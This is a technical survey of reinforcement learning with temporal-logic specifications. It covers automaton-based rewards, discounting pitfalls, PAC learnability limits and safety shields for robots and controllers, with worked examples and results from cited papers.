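A terminal reward suits tasks that end, but a patrol robot that must keep returning to two rooms never finishes. *Certified Reinforcement Learning with Logic Guidance* (Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening, 2019) computes a reward for such tasks directly from a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton. The automaton can have several accepting sets of states, and it accepts a trace that visits every set infinitely often. For the rule `G F at_A and G F at_B`, one set records visits to room A and the other records visits to room B.

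The training program keeps a list of the sets that the agent still has to visit, called the accepting frontier. After each step:

1. It updates the automaton's state from the propositions that are now true.
2. If the new state belongs to a set in the frontier, it gives the agent a positive reward and removes that set. Otherwise, the reward is zero or close to it.
3. If the removed set was the last one, it refills the frontier with all the other sets.

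A robot that visits A, A, B, B and A receives rewards for the first, third and fifth visits. It cannot collect more by staying in A. The program needs only the automaton, its current state and the frontier, not the transition probabilities.

Hasanbeig and colleagues prove that, for an MDP with finitely many states, Q-learning with this reward converges to a policy that satisfies the rule with the highest possible probability. Q-learning keeps a table of estimated future rewards for every state and action and updates it after each step. If no policy can satisfy the rule, the method converges to one that visits as many different accepting sets as possible. For continuous states, a neural network replaces the table, and the support for the method is experimental.

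Hasanbeig and colleagues appear to be wrong in claiming that the frontier depends only on the automaton's current state and that the agent therefore does not need to observe it. Suppose the robot is in a corridor between A and B. The automaton can be in the same state, "neither room at present", whether the robot last visited A or B, but the frontier contains B in the first case and A in the second. A policy that takes only the robot's position and the automaton state as input must send the robot the same way in both cases, so the frontier has to be part of the observation, for the same reason as the stop-sign flag.

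### How discounting can favour the wrong policy

The proof also needs a suitable discount. Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues (2019) warn in *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* that earlier rewards based on Rabin and Büchi automata may not lead to a policy that satisfies the rule with probability 1, even if one exists.

This can happen with ordinary discounting. Suppose a robot must return to its base infinitely often and can choose between two routes. The long route takes 20 steps and always works. The short route takes two steps, but the robot has a 50% chance of getting stuck for good before its first return. With one point per return and γ = 0.99, the long route is worth 4.5 points and the short route 24.6. The agent prefers the route that fails half the time because successful runs collect rewards much faster.

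Bozkurt and colleagues use two discount factors. In an accepting state, the agent receives a reward of 1 − γ_B and discounts future rewards by γ_B. In every other state, it receives no reward and discounts by γ, which is much closer to 1. They prove that a policy's value approaches its probability of satisfying the rule as γ approaches 1, provided that (1 − γ)/(1 − γ_B) approaches 0.

| | Long route | Short route |
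|---|---|---|
| Probability of satisfying the rule | 1 | 0.5 |
| Value with ordinary discounting, γ = 0.99 | 4.5 | 24.6 |
| Value with γ_B = 0.99 and γ = 0.9999 | 0.840 | 0.495 |

With the second method, the agent chooses the long route. Bozkurt and colleagues prove that Q-learning converges to the best policy for these rewards, again for a finite MDP.

### Limits on learning guarantees

A guarantee of convergence does not limit how long learning takes. A probably approximately correct (PAC) algorithm gives a stronger guarantee. In any environment, it returns a nearly optimal policy with high probability, after a number of samples that can be bounded in advance from the size of the model and the required accuracy. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (2021) proves that such an algorithm exists for an LTL formula if and only if the formula is finitary, meaning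 that a fixed number of steps is always enough to determine whether the formula holds.

Even `F at_goal` fails this test. Suppose a robot must choose between two identical-looking rooms. In one, each attempt to open the exit succeeds with a tiny probability p, so the robot reaches its goal with probability 1 if it keeps trying forever. In the other, the exit never opens. No fixed number of samples N is enough for every environment, because p could be 1/(1000N), and the robot would then almost certainly see no success during learning and have to guess which room to choose.

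A deadline removes this problem. If the robot has only 1,000 steps to reach the goal, a room with a very small p is almost as bad as one with no exit, so choosing the wrong one makes little difference. WiseMove's 20-second episodes impose such a deadline, which makes its rules finitary, but the guarantee would not extend to a neural network.

The theorem is compatible with the convergence results of Hasanbeig and Bozkurt and their colleagues because those hold only after infinitely many observations. *LTL-Constrained Policy Optimization with Cycle Experience Replay* (Shah, Voloshin and colleagues, 2024) lists several assumptions that researchers have used to guarantee results from finite learning. One is a known lower limit on the transition probabilities. If the robot's designer knows that p is either zero or at least 0.01, 459 failed attempts are enough to rule out a working exit with 99%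 confidence.

### Rewarding partial progress

A reward given only in accepting states may also come too rarely. Shah and colleagues study agents that must satisfy a rule while collecting ordinary rewards, such as bonus points scattered around a map. Their agent maximises the ordinary reward plus λ times the reward for the rule. If it never happens to satisfy the rule early in training, it receives only the bonus points and learns to ignore the rule.

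Cycle experience replay (CyclER) first lists the paths through the automaton that lead to an accepting state and the cycles that return to one. After each attempt, it credits the agent with the path on which the agent got furthest. If a path has n transitions, each transition the agent completes is worth 1/n.

Suppose an agent must visit red, green and yellow regions over and over and always avoid blue, and it has visited red and then green. One path in the automaton requires all three colours at once, and the agent has made no progress on it. A second requires red and then yellow and green together, and would give the agent 1/2. A third requires red, green and yellow in turn, and would give it 2/3. CyclER uses the third path because it gives the highest reward. It rewards each transition only once between visits to accepting states, so the agent can't get more reward by repeating a transition.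 The policy's input includes the transitions already taken, which avoids the problem with the hidden frontier.

Shah and colleagues compared CyclER with LCER, a method that rewards only accepting states. The table gives the average number of visits to an accepting state per test run.

| Method | Coloured regions | Robot visiting zones | Robot pressing buttons |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyclER | 2.0 | 1.8 | 2.6 |
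| LCER | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| LCER without ordinary rewards | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.6 |

LCER collected far more bonus points in the first and third environments, as expected of an agent that ignores the rule. Removing the bonuses helped LCER, but not enough to match CyclER, so distraction by the bonuses explains only part of the gap. For the two robots, CyclER also used a measure of distance to the next subgoal that LCER lacked, so the robot results don't isolate the effect of crediting completed transitions.

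CyclER's performance depends on λ. With coloured regions, the agent made no visits at λ = 100 and an average of two at λ = 300. Shah and colleagues give a formula for a sufficiently large λ, but it requires knowing how much worse the best non-optimal policies are, which is rarely possible, so they treat λ as a setting to tune. If λ is too low, the agent looks successful by its total reward but never completes the task.

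### Learning tasks in advance

The methods described so far learn one rule at a time. *DeepLTL* (Jackermeier and Abate, 2024) trains one policy to follow rules it has not seen before. During training, the agent receives random sequences of things to reach and avoid, such as "reach green while avoiding blue, then reach yellow". It gets a reward of 1 for completing the sequence and −1 for touching something it should avoid. Either event ends the episode.

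When given a new rule, the program translates it into a Büchi automaton and lists the sequences that lead from the current automaton state to acceptance. It selects the sequence with the highest predicted value and follows it until the automaton changes state. An agent that may go to green or yellow but must avoid blue can therefore choose whichever goal is safer to reach before it sets off.

Jackermeier and Abate tested 16 complex tasks in three simulated environments, training each method five times for 15 million steps. DeepLTL succeeded in 86% to 100% of episodes, depending on the task, and had or tied for the highest success rate on every task. LTL2Action, which gives its network the formula that remains after progression, had success rates from 7% to 100%. GCRL-LTL failed completely on one task but exceeded 80% on 12 of the others.

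DeepLTL deliberately gives up some reliability for speed. Jackermeier and Abate show that an agent can come close to the highest probability of satisfying a rule if it discounts only its visits to accepting states and not the steps between them. The possible loss in probability is at most

2 × log(1/γ) × O

where O is the largest expected number of accepting visits, under any policy, in runs that fail. If O is 5, the loss is at most about 0.10 for γ = 0.99 and 0.01 for γ = 0.999. But O is usually unknown, and this kind of discounting gives the agent no reason to hurry.

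In their experiments they therefore discount every step. With γ = 0.99, a route that reaches the goal in ten steps with probability 0.95 is worth 0.86, while one that takes 100 steps and always succeeds is worth 0.37, so the agent chooses the riskier route. That may be acceptable for collecting coloured tokens, but the designer of a safety-critical controller would have to consider this trade-off when choosing γ.

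### Separating safety from reward

*Automaton Constrained Q-Learning* (Manganaris, Giammarino and Qureshi, 2025) avoids that trade-off by learning safety separately. Its method, ACQL, checks each state of the automaton for transitions that make acceptance impossible. The conditions that prevent these transitions become the state's safety rule, and the remaining transitions supply its subgoals. The safety rule can therefore change during a task; for example, a robot may have to avoid a region only until it reaches its first goal.

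The agent learns two functions. One estimates future reward, and the other predicts the worst safety value after an action. This value is negative if the agent will break the rule. The agent chooses the action with the highest estimated reward among those with a positive safety prediction, so high reward can't compensate for a predicted violation, although the prediction can be wrong. The proof of convergence assumes finitely many states and actions and holds only in the limit.

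Manganaris and colleagues tested five tasks with a simulated point, a quadcopter and a four-legged robot. Average success rates ranged from 60% to 100%. No finite test can confirm that a robot will patrol forever, so for the endless patrol task they counted an episode as a success if the robot completed at least one loop and never broke the safety rule.

A large penalty alone seems to be an unreliable way to teach an agent a safety rule. The Logical Options Framework, an older method used for comparison, learns a separate policy for each subgoal and subtracts 1,000 points for every unsafe step. It succeeded in 76% to 100% of episodes on tasks without a safety rule, but in no more than 15% on tasks with one. WiseMove's penalties worked much better, but its designers had also divided the driving into short manoeuvres and chosen extra rules for each.

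Two further tests show which parts of ACQL matter. ACQL normally learns from failed attempts by treating a place the robot reached as if it had been the goal. Without this, average success fell from 91.5% to 12.9%. In the other test, the researchers replaced the prediction of the worst safety value with a prediction of the total cost of future violations, and success on tasks with safety rules fell from 75.4% to 4.6%. The drop is large even though the starting figure is uncertain: the main results imply 87.5% for ACQL on the same tasks, so the 75.4% may come from different training runs.

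Averages over training runs can also hide complete failures. On the task with a temporary safety rule, ACQL's point robot had a mean success rate of 60.0% over five training runs, with a standard deviation of 54.8. Three runs that always succeeded and two that never did would produce exactly these figures. In that case, none of the trained policies would have a success rate near 60%, and an engineer would need to test each one separately.

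## Trials in which the check blocks unsafe actions

An agent that learns from penalties usually has to break a rule before it learns to obey it. A shield avoids this by blocking unsafe actions, but it needs a model of how actions affect the environment. In the trials below, an engineer supplied this model in advance. Other shields use a model estimated from data.

### Constructing a shield

A monitor for the stop-sign rule reports a violation only after the car has left the stop region, which is too late to brake. A shield has to act earlier, so it needs the set of states from which the car can still stop. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, compute this set before training begins.

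1. Translate the rule into an automaton with an error state, such as q₂ for the stop sign.
2. Describe the environment by a second automaton, the abstraction. It must allow everything the real environment can do, but it can leave out irrelevant detail and needs no probabilities.
3. Form the product of the two automata and treat it as a game. At each step the environment chooses what the agent observes, and the agent chooses an action.
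4. Find the winning region, the set of states from which the agent can avoid the error forever, whatever the environment does.
5. In each state, allow exactly those actions that are certain to keep the game in the winning region.

The fourth step works backwards from the error to find lost states, in which no choice of actions can prevent a violation. Suppose a car in the stop region has d cells left before the region ends and moves v cells per step. Each action lowers, keeps or raises the speed by one, and the car then moves at the new speed. With v = 2 and d = 0, even braking carries the car one cell out of the region, so this state is lost. With v = 3 and d = 2, braking leads to that lost state and the other actions take the car straight out of the region, so this state is also lost, even though braking would delay the violation until the second step. The algorithm keeps adding lost states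 until it finds no more.

In this example, a car at speed v needs v(v − 1)/2 cells to stop. At speed 3 with six cells left, the shield gives the following results.

| Action | New speed | Cells left | Cells needed to stop | Shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | 2 | 4 | 1 | allows |
| Hold speed | 3 | 3 | 3 | allows |
| Accelerate | 4 | 2 | 6 | blocks |

Alshiekh and colleagues use a water tank to show how a shield handles uncertainty. The tank holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. An open valve always lets in between one and two litres a second, and the outflow is always between zero and one litre a second. To limit wear, the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. If the valve opens, the level can rise by six litres before the valve may close again, so the shield forbids opening it above 93 litres. If the valve closes, the level can fall by three litres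 before it may reopen, so the shield forbids closing it below four litres. The product for this task has 602 states.

At each step, the shield updates its stored product state using the latest observation and action, then looks up the allowed actions. A preemptive shield gives the agent a list of these actions to choose from. A post-posed shield lets the agent choose any action and replaces the choice if it is unsafe. The post-posed version also works with an agent that has finished learning and has no information about the shield.

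### What the proof guarantees

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that every trace of the shielded system satisfies the safety rule and that the shield always leaves the agent at least one action. The proof does not depend on what the agent has learned, so it holds throughout training, even if the agent acts at random. It requires the system to start inside the winning region.

They also prove that the shield interferes as little as possible given its abstraction. It blocks an action only if some environment that fits the abstraction and everything observed so far could then cause a violation, whatever the agent did next. A shield with a coarse abstraction may therefore block many actions that would be harmless in the real environment.

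A third result is that any learning algorithm that converges on ordinary MDPs also converges with a shield, because the environment and the shield together form another MDP. In general, the agent must observe the shield's state as well as the environment's, just as an agent with history-dependent rewards must observe the monitor's state. The algorithm converges to the best policy the shield permits, which may be worse than the best policy overall.

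The shield's protection depends on a correct abstraction. If the environment does something the abstraction excludes, the construction counts the game as won, because the shield only has to handle events the abstraction allows. In the tank example, all such outcomes lead to a single state in which the shield allows every action from then on. If a faulty valve let in three litres a second, which the abstraction excludes, the shield would stop protecting the tank. Engineers should therefore add an alarm or a safe fallback for that state.

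### Four trials with exact shields

Alshiekh and colleagues tested their shields in four simulated settings.

| Setting | Safety rule | Time to construct the shield | Effect on learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot on a grid | Avoid walls; also avoid either a moving opponent or more than two steps in a row on a bomb | 0.6 to 2 s | Tended to be faster |
| Car driving around a block | Avoid the walls | 2 s | Faster |
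| *Seaquest*, a submarine video game | Surface before oxygen runs out, but not too early without divers | not stated | No change |
| Water tank | Keep the level in range and hold each valve setting | under 1 s | Much faster |

The shielded agents didn't break the rules, while the unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training. In *Seaquest*, the agent learned from screen images, but the shield read the submarine's depth, oxygen and passengers directly from the simulator, so the trial did not test whether a shield can work from camera images.

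The evidence on learning speed is less precise than the proof, because Alshiekh and colleagues present it as curves and, for most of them, do not state the number of training runs. In the grid worlds, the agent could rank up to three actions, and whenever the shield rejected some of them, the agent updated its estimates for all the rejected actions as well as the executed one. Some of the faster learning probably came from these extra updates.

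### Shields that allow some risk

An exact shield blocks every action that could lead to a violation, even if the probability is only one in a million. On an icy road, this may rule out driving altogether. A probabilistic shield instead uses an MDP to calculate the chance that each action leads to a violation, assuming the agent acts as safely as possible afterwards, and blocks the action if that chance is too high.

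Suppose three actions avoid a violation with probabilities 0.99, 0.95 and 0.60. If the shield allows only actions with at least 0.9 times the highest of these probabilities, the limit is 0.891 and the first two actions pass. Shields set the limit in different ways, and a factor of 0.9 can be much stricter when it applies to the probability of a violation.

| Rule for allowing an action | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
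|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of safety at least 0.9 times the best | allowed | allowed | blocked |
| 0.9 times the risk no higher than the lowest risk | allowed | blocked | blocked |
| Risk no higher than 0.05 | allowed | allowed | blocked |

The difference is largest if one action carries no risk. The first rule then allows actions with a risk of up to 10%, while the second allows only actions with no risk. The third rule can leave the agent without any allowed action in a dangerous state, so a shield that uses it needs a fallback, such as allowing the action with the lowest risk.

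None of these rules limits the total risk. If an agent takes an independent risk of 1% at each of 100 steps, the probability of at least one violation is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

To keep the total at 1%, the limit per step would have to be about 0.01%. A limit that low would make the shield almost as strict as an exact one, and the total could still exceed 1% if the task ran for longer than 100 steps.

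### Limiting the total risk

*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák et al., 2026) studies shields that limit the probability of a violation over the whole run. Such a shield generally needs to track how much risk the agent has already taken. Suppose a robot passes three points. It can choose whether to take a 10% risk at each of the first two, and it cannot avoid a 10% risk at the third. If the limit is 20%, the robot may take one of the optional risks, for a total of 19%, but taking both would raise the total to 27.1%. Whether the shield should allow the second risk therefore depends on whether the robot took the first.

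An ideal shield would make every agent safe and never interfere with an agent that is already safe. Exact shields achieve both, but Heck and colleagues prove that for any limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is a five-state MDP in which no shield, even one with memory, can do so.

The proof uses a situation like this. A coin toss sends a robot into one of two rooms. Each room has a safe exit and an exit that is certain to break the rule, and the limit on the total risk is 50%. A robot that would take the bad exit in only one of the rooms meets the limit, whichever room that is. A shield that never interferes with a robot that meets the limit must therefore permit the bad exit in both rooms. But then a robot that always takes the bad exit breaks the rule every time. The shield can't distinguish these robots because it observes only what a robot does in the room it enters, not what it would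 have done in the other.

Heck and colleagues offer several compromises. An optimistic shield assumes that the agent would have acted as safely as possible in every situation that did not arise. It adds up the extra risk along the actual path, weighting each choice by the probability of reaching it, and intervenes once the sum exceeds the allowance. It never interferes with a safe agent, but the total risk can exceed the limit. A pessimistic shield assumes the worst about the situations that did not arise, which keeps the total risk within the limit but blocks far more actions.

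For the robot with three points, the lowest achievable risk is 10%, so a limit of 20% allows 10 more percentage points. Taking the first optional risk with probability one half adds 4.5 percentage points, so the optimistic shield permits it. The pessimistic shield starts from the worst possible total of 27.1%, which must fall by 7.1 percentage points before the shield permits a risk. The robot's choice lowers the worst case by only 4.05 percentage points, so the shield blocks it.

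A more useful compromise is a saturated shield, which is safe but would become unsafe if it permitted any additional policy. In the two-room example, one such shield permits the bad exit only on the left and another only on the right. Heck and colleagues build toward a saturated shield incrementally. They start with a shield that allows only the safest actions, then consider recorded choices one at a time, each with the history that led to it. After adding a choice, they calculate the highest total risk that any permitted policy could now reach, and they keep the choice only if that risk is within the limit. The order matters because an unimportant choice added early can use up the risk allowance needed for a better one.

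The shield can also grow while the agent is running, but only between episodes. Suppose it updated as soon as the robot in the two-room example proposed the bad exit. In the left room, it would calculate that permitting this exit keeps the total at 50%, and would allow it. It would do the same in the right room if the coin had landed the other way. Each calculation is correct on its own, but a robot that always chooses the bad exit would again break the rule every time. Faster incremental checking would not help, because the error comes from making the permission depend on the coin toss.

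The researchers tested their shields on three grid tasks and a power-management task in which a battery can run out. The table gives results for agents trained for reward without regard to safety. Each cell shows the total risk, then the share of actions the shield allowed.

| Task and limit | Exact shield | Limit per step | Grown between episodes | Built from recorded choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
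| Slippery corridor, 20% | 0%, 2% | 12.5%, 74% | 12.5%, 94% | 12.5%, 97% |
| Power management, 5% | 0%, 77% | 47.9%, 100% | 4.7%, 84% | 5.0%, 85% |
| Drone delivery, 20% | 0%, 21% | 24.0%, 100% | 16.0%, 54% | 20.0%, 66% |
| Larger drone delivery, 20% | 0%, 16% | 13.9%, 92% | 19.7%, 73% | 20.0%, 74% |

In the power-management task, the shield with a limit per step had no effect, and the total risk was nearly ten times the limit. In the larger drone task, the same kind of shield stayed within the limit and allowed more actions than the shields with a guarantee. A limit per step can work well, but an engineer has to calculate or measure the total risk before relying on one.

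The guarantee takes some computing time. The exact shield handled 2,200 to 2,900 queries a second, including simulation, compared with 700 to 1,800 for the shield that grows between episodes. Even at 700 queries a second, each takes about 1.4 milliseconds on average, which is fast enough for an agent that makes ten decisions a second. However, the models had only between 15 and about 87,000 states, and the growing shield slowed down in proportion to the length of the episode. It also needed up to about 430 MB more memory because it stores the choices it has permitted.

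### Computing the shield during operation

A shield computed in advance covers every state, including those the agent never visits, and the number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables. In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) analyse only states that the agent may reach soon. Their method suits tasks in which the agent does not have to decide at every step. For example, a service robot in a corridor has no real decision to make until the next junction, so the shield can analyse the upcoming states before the robot gets there.

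As soon as the robot leaves one junction, the shield computes where the robot will be at its next junction and where the other moving agents could be by then. For each action available there, it builds a small MDP of the following k steps and calculates the lowest achievable probability of a violation. When the robot arrives, the shield looks up the results for the agents' actual positions and blocks actions whose risk is too high compared with the safest one. The smaller models make the computation faster, and the calculations can run in parallel.

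If the robot walks for four seconds between junctions, the shield has four seconds to finish its analysis. This is longer than the average analysis takes in the settings for which Könighofer and colleagues recommend the method, but they give no upper limit for the worst case. The agent must therefore be able to wait safely if the analysis runs late, which is usually possible for a robot in a corridor but often not for a car in traffic. The computation also grows quickly with the number of other agents. If each of them can follow 20 routes within the next k steps, two agents give 400 combinations and four give 160,000.

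A short horizon k can let the agent enter a situation in which every action is dangerous, while a long one makes each model larger. Könighofer and colleagues recommend a horizon longer than the distance between neighbouring decision points. They tested the method on a two-player version of the game *Snake*, which has so many states that analysing them all in advance takes a lot of computation. They report that the shield could be computed efficiently during play, but a game is a weak test of the deadline problem because a late answer causes no harm.

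### Repairing a rule when the model is wrong

If the environment breaks an assumption behind the shield, the rules may contradict one another. In *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*, Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025) study a mine pump that must run after the water rises too high. The pump must also stay off after a methane alarm, because running it could cause an explosion. The original specification assumes that high water and methane never occur together. When they do, no action satisfies both rules.

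The specification uses GR(1), a fragment of LTL in which a list of assumptions about the environment implies a list of guarantees by the controller. Constructing a controller for such a specification takes polynomial time, which makes it realistic to construct a new shield during operation.

A monitor checks the assumptions at every step. If one fails, the agent pauses, and a learning program weakens the assumptions until they fit the observed trace. A synthesis tool then tests whether a controller can still meet all the guarantees. If it can't, the tool returns a strategy by which the environment could force the controller to violate a guarantee, and the learning program uses that strategy to weaken the guarantees as well. In the mine, the repaired rule requires the pump to run after high water only if there is no methane.

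The researchers also wanted the agent to remain able to reach its goal of repeatedly clearing high water. The synthesis tool showed that this was impossible under the original assumptions, because methane could persist forever, so they added the assumption that a methane-free period of two steps keeps recurring. The shield blocks actions that would make the goal unreachable, but it does not force the agent to pursue the goal, so the agent could still put off clearing the water indefinitely.

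Georgescu and colleagues trained each learning agent ten times under the original assumption and then tested it in a mine where high water and methane could coincide.

| Controller | Average reward in the test | Obeyed the repaired rule | Steps overridden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning agent without a shield | −672 | 0% | none |
| Learning agent with the original shield | −747 | 0% | 40% |
| Learning agent with the repairing shield | −765 | 100% | 19% |
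| Fixed controller built from the repaired rule | −1,018 | 100% | none |

A shielded learning agent can be worth using instead of a fixed controller. Both obeyed the rule, but the agent could choose to pump at cheaper times when the shield allowed it.

They also changed *Seaquest* so that the submarine used oxygen twice as fast below a certain level. The original shield then failed completely. The repairing shield protected the oxygen supply in every test and dropped only the obligations to reach certain depths that could no longer be met. Its average score was 58.8, compared with 75.6 for a shield built with the repaired rule from the start, but five training runs are too few to establish a difference. Agents trained with two methods that learn safety as a constraint on the policy also never ran out of oxygen, but scored only about 20.

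The perfect compliance figures are for the repaired rule, which is weaker than the original. Georgescu and colleagues prove that a repair fits the observed events, that a controller can carry out the new specification, and that the repair never makes an assumption or a guarantee stricter. They do not prove that the weakened rule is acceptable to the people who depend on it. In the mine, the repair allows high water to remain for as long as methane is present. Engineers can review the changes because they are readable formulas, but an automatic repair takes effect before anyone has done so. The pause is another limitation, because a moving car can't stop while the program searches for a repair, as a submarine in a simulator can.

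### Fixed rules with moving targets

A rule can stay the same while the places it refers to move. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning Under Dynamic Temporal Logic Constraints* (Yüksel, Buyukkocak and Aksaray, 2026) considers a robot that must keep visiting a charging station mounted on a moving vehicle. The robot has the station's current position and top speed but not its future path. The rules are written in signal temporal logic, which is related to LTL and handles continuous measurements and explicit time limits.

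The method uses a control barrier function, a number that must stay at or above zero, instead of an automaton. Here the function is the time left until the deadline minus the time the robot would need to reach the station in the worst case. Suppose the station is 20 metres away and can move at 1 metre per second, and the deadline is in 30 seconds. If the station moves directly away the whole time, the robot has 50 metres to cover. If the robot's top speed is 3 metres per second and wind can slow it by 0.5 metres per second, it needs 20 seconds, which leaves a margin of 10 seconds. At each step, a small optimisation program makes the smallest change to the agent's chosen movement that keeps the margin at or above zero.

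In simulation, a robot that had to visit one of two moving chargers within every 90 steps did so in 99.56% of training episodes. With two randomly moving targets and a moving charger, each with its own deadline, the success rate was 95.2%. In most of the failures, the robot arrived slightly late. Yüksel and colleagues allow the program to relax the condition when the robot can't move fast enough, and they prove a limit on the resulting delay. But that limit depends on how far the program relaxes the condition, so an engineer cannot know it before the run. The method also assumes that the robot can immediately move in any direction, which excludes cars.

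### Making shields easier to apply

Shields have been hard to add to ordinary training programs because the tools for constructing shields and those for reinforcement learning come from different fields. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) presents `tempestpy`, a Python library that connects them. The user supplies a model, a safety property and a risk limit. The library calculates the risk of every action in every state once, before training. It then places the shield around the simulated environment through Gymnasium, a widely used interface for reinforcement learning.

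The user still has to write the model and a function that translates the agent's observations into the model's states. A mistake in either can make the shield approve unsafe actions. For a family of small grid worlds, the library generates the model from the environment, so the two always match. This is convenient for learning the method, but trials in these worlds do not test how well shields work when the model is inaccurate.

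Pranger and Könighofer trained agents in two such worlds, running each setting five times. In the first, the agent could slip into lava on its way to a goal. Agents with shields that limited risk to 1% or 0.1% earned high reward early in training and had few accidents, while the unshielded agent kept falling in throughout training. In the second, an opponent tried to catch the agent. With a risk limit of zero, the shielded agent quickly learned to reach the goal, but the unshielded agent never learned to avoid the opponent.

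The library applies its limit to each action separately, so the accumulation described above can occur unless the limit is zero. The current version also lists every state of the model individually, which restricts it to small models.

### Does blocking make agents learn worse?

In most of these trials, the shielded agents learned at least as fast as the unshielded ones, despite the objection that an agent can't find the best policy if it may not try every action. Könighofer and colleagues found that shielded agents performed better during learning in all their experiments, and Alshiekh and colleagues found no case in which a shielded agent did worse.

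These results come mainly from tasks in which an unsafe action also loses reward. A crash brings a penalty and often ends the episode, so blocking crashes saves the agent from using attempts to learn only how to avoid them. The result is different when following the rule takes time away from earning reward. The robot that had to recharge earned less than an unconstrained one, and less still under the stricter combination of deadlines. Most of that loss comes from the rule itself, and an agent that followed the rule without a shield would lose that reward too.

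A shield can cause further loss by blocking safe actions or giving misleading feedback. The exact shield in the slippery corridor blocked 98% of the greedy agent's choices, although the agent's total risk without a shield was only 12.5%. In one of Alshiekh and colleagues' grid worlds, only the agent that ranked three actions and received no penalty for blocked ones found the shortest path. Agents that proposed a single action or received penalties took longer routes.

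The stronger objection is that the agent comes to depend on the shield. An agent that never crashes has no reason to rate actions that would cause a crash below the alternatives. With a post-posed shield, the agent may even learn to prefer the unsafe action. If it chooses to accelerate towards a wall and the shield brakes instead, the agent credits acceleration with the good result.

Könighofer and colleagues compared the final policies of agents trained with and without shields. In most experiments, the policies from shielded training behaved less safely. They also tried shields that penalized the agent for every blocked action, which should have taught it what to avoid, but the problem remained. They conclude that an agent trained with a shield also needs one in operation.

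This makes the shield a permanent part of the controller, and its failure is more dangerous than that of a temporary training aid. The share of actions the shield overrides roughly measures how much the agent depends on it. In the mine, the repairing shield still replaced the trained agent's choice in 19% of steps.

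## Trials in which a learned model or policy is rechecked

Most of the shields in the previous section need an engineer to describe in advance what each action can lead to, and the probabilistic ones also need to know how likely each outcome is. Often nobody knows these probabilities, but a program can estimate them from what happens when the agent acts. The verifier then has to run again as the estimates improve, in a loop:

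1. The agent acts, and the program counts how often each action in each state led to each next state.
2. The program turns the counts into a range for each transition probability.
3. The verifier calculates the risk of each action under the worst probabilities within these ranges.
4. The program updates the shield or the training signal, and the agent continues.

Counts from earlier rounds stay valid as long as the environment does not change, so the program can keep adding to them. The verifier could also keep its earlier results and recompute only those that the new counts affect, but the shields described below run a full check each time.

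### How much data a bound needs

An interval MDP gives each transition a range of possible probabilities instead of a single number. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, calculate the ranges with Hoeffding's inequality. Suppose the agent has taken an action N times in some state, and a particular outcome followed in a fraction p̂ of those attempts. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true probability lies within

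η = √(ln(2/δ) / (2N))

of p̂. For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and ln(2/δ) is about 3.69. After 100 visits, η is √(3.69/200), or about 0.136. After 10,000 visits it is about 0.014. A range ten times narrower therefore takes a hundred times as many visits.

This calculation covers one transition, but a shield relies on many ranges at once. If each of 1,000 ranges has a 5% chance of being wrong, about 50 of them could be wrong. The usual remedy is to divide δ by the number of transitions, because the chance that at least one range is wrong is at most the sum of the separate chances.

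| Transitions covered at 95% confidence | η after 100 visits each | η after 10,000 visits each | Visits needed, compared with one transition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.136 | 0.014 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 0.230 | 0.023 | 2.9 times |
| 1,000,000 | 0.296 | 0.030 | 4.7 times |

Covering many transitions at once takes fairly little data, but visiting them all takes more. With 1,000 states and four actions, 10,000 visits to each state-action pair add up to 40 million visits. An agent that learns to avoid a dangerous place also collects little data there.

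Hoeffding's inequality also needs more data than necessary for rare events, because η is the same whether an outcome is common or rare. Suppose an action has never led to a crash. At 95% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality needs 738 attempts to show that the crash risk is below 5%. The Clopper–Pearson interval, which uses the exact binomial distribution, needs only 72. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) uses this interval for its shields.

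### Checking the worst case

Suppose an action's risk lies between 10% and 30%, and the limit is 20%. A robust shield uses the 30% figure and blocks the action, while an optimistic shield uses 10% and allows it. If an action has several outcomes, the robust calculation gives the most dangerous ones as much probability as their ranges allow, while keeping the total at 1.

Galesloot and colleagues apply the robust calculation once, to a fixed set of recorded data. They prove that, at the chosen confidence level, every action the shield allows has a true risk within the limit, provided that the agent acts as safely as possible afterwards. The limit applies to each action separately, so the total risk can still build up over a run. The proof also requires the set of possible transitions to be known. The rule is a single until-formula, "not unsafe until the target", with a bound on its probability.

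Each experiment was run 1,000 times. In a Pac-Man maze with about 118,000 states, the average of the ten worst results with a shield was better than the average of all results without one, whatever the size of the data set. But on a simulated frozen lake, small data sets produced shielded policies that avoided the holes but never reached the goal.

### Adaptive shielding

Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, run this calculation inside the training loop. Their agent starts with no data and can only begin episodes from the normal starting state, so it cannot practise dangerous situations in a simulator first. They give the program all the states and possible transitions but none of the probabilities, which they assume do not change.

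By default, the program re-estimates the model every 1,000 episodes and computes a new shield with the model checker PRISM. The shield allows an action if the agent can then stay safe for the next 100 steps with a probability of at least 95%. If no action qualifies, the shield allows every action whose probability of staying safe is within one percentage point of the highest. The property checked is that the agent stays in safe states for a set number of steps, rather than an arbitrary LTL formula.

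At each step, with probability 0.95, the agent takes the best action the shield allows. Otherwise it picks at random from all actions, including blocked ones. Brorholt and colleagues added this exception because a robust shield can't distinguish a dangerous action from one the agent has hardly tried. It blocks both, so the agent collects no more data on either, and a harmless action can stay blocked permanently. When they restricted random choices to allowed actions, the agent missed better routes in two of the five test environments.

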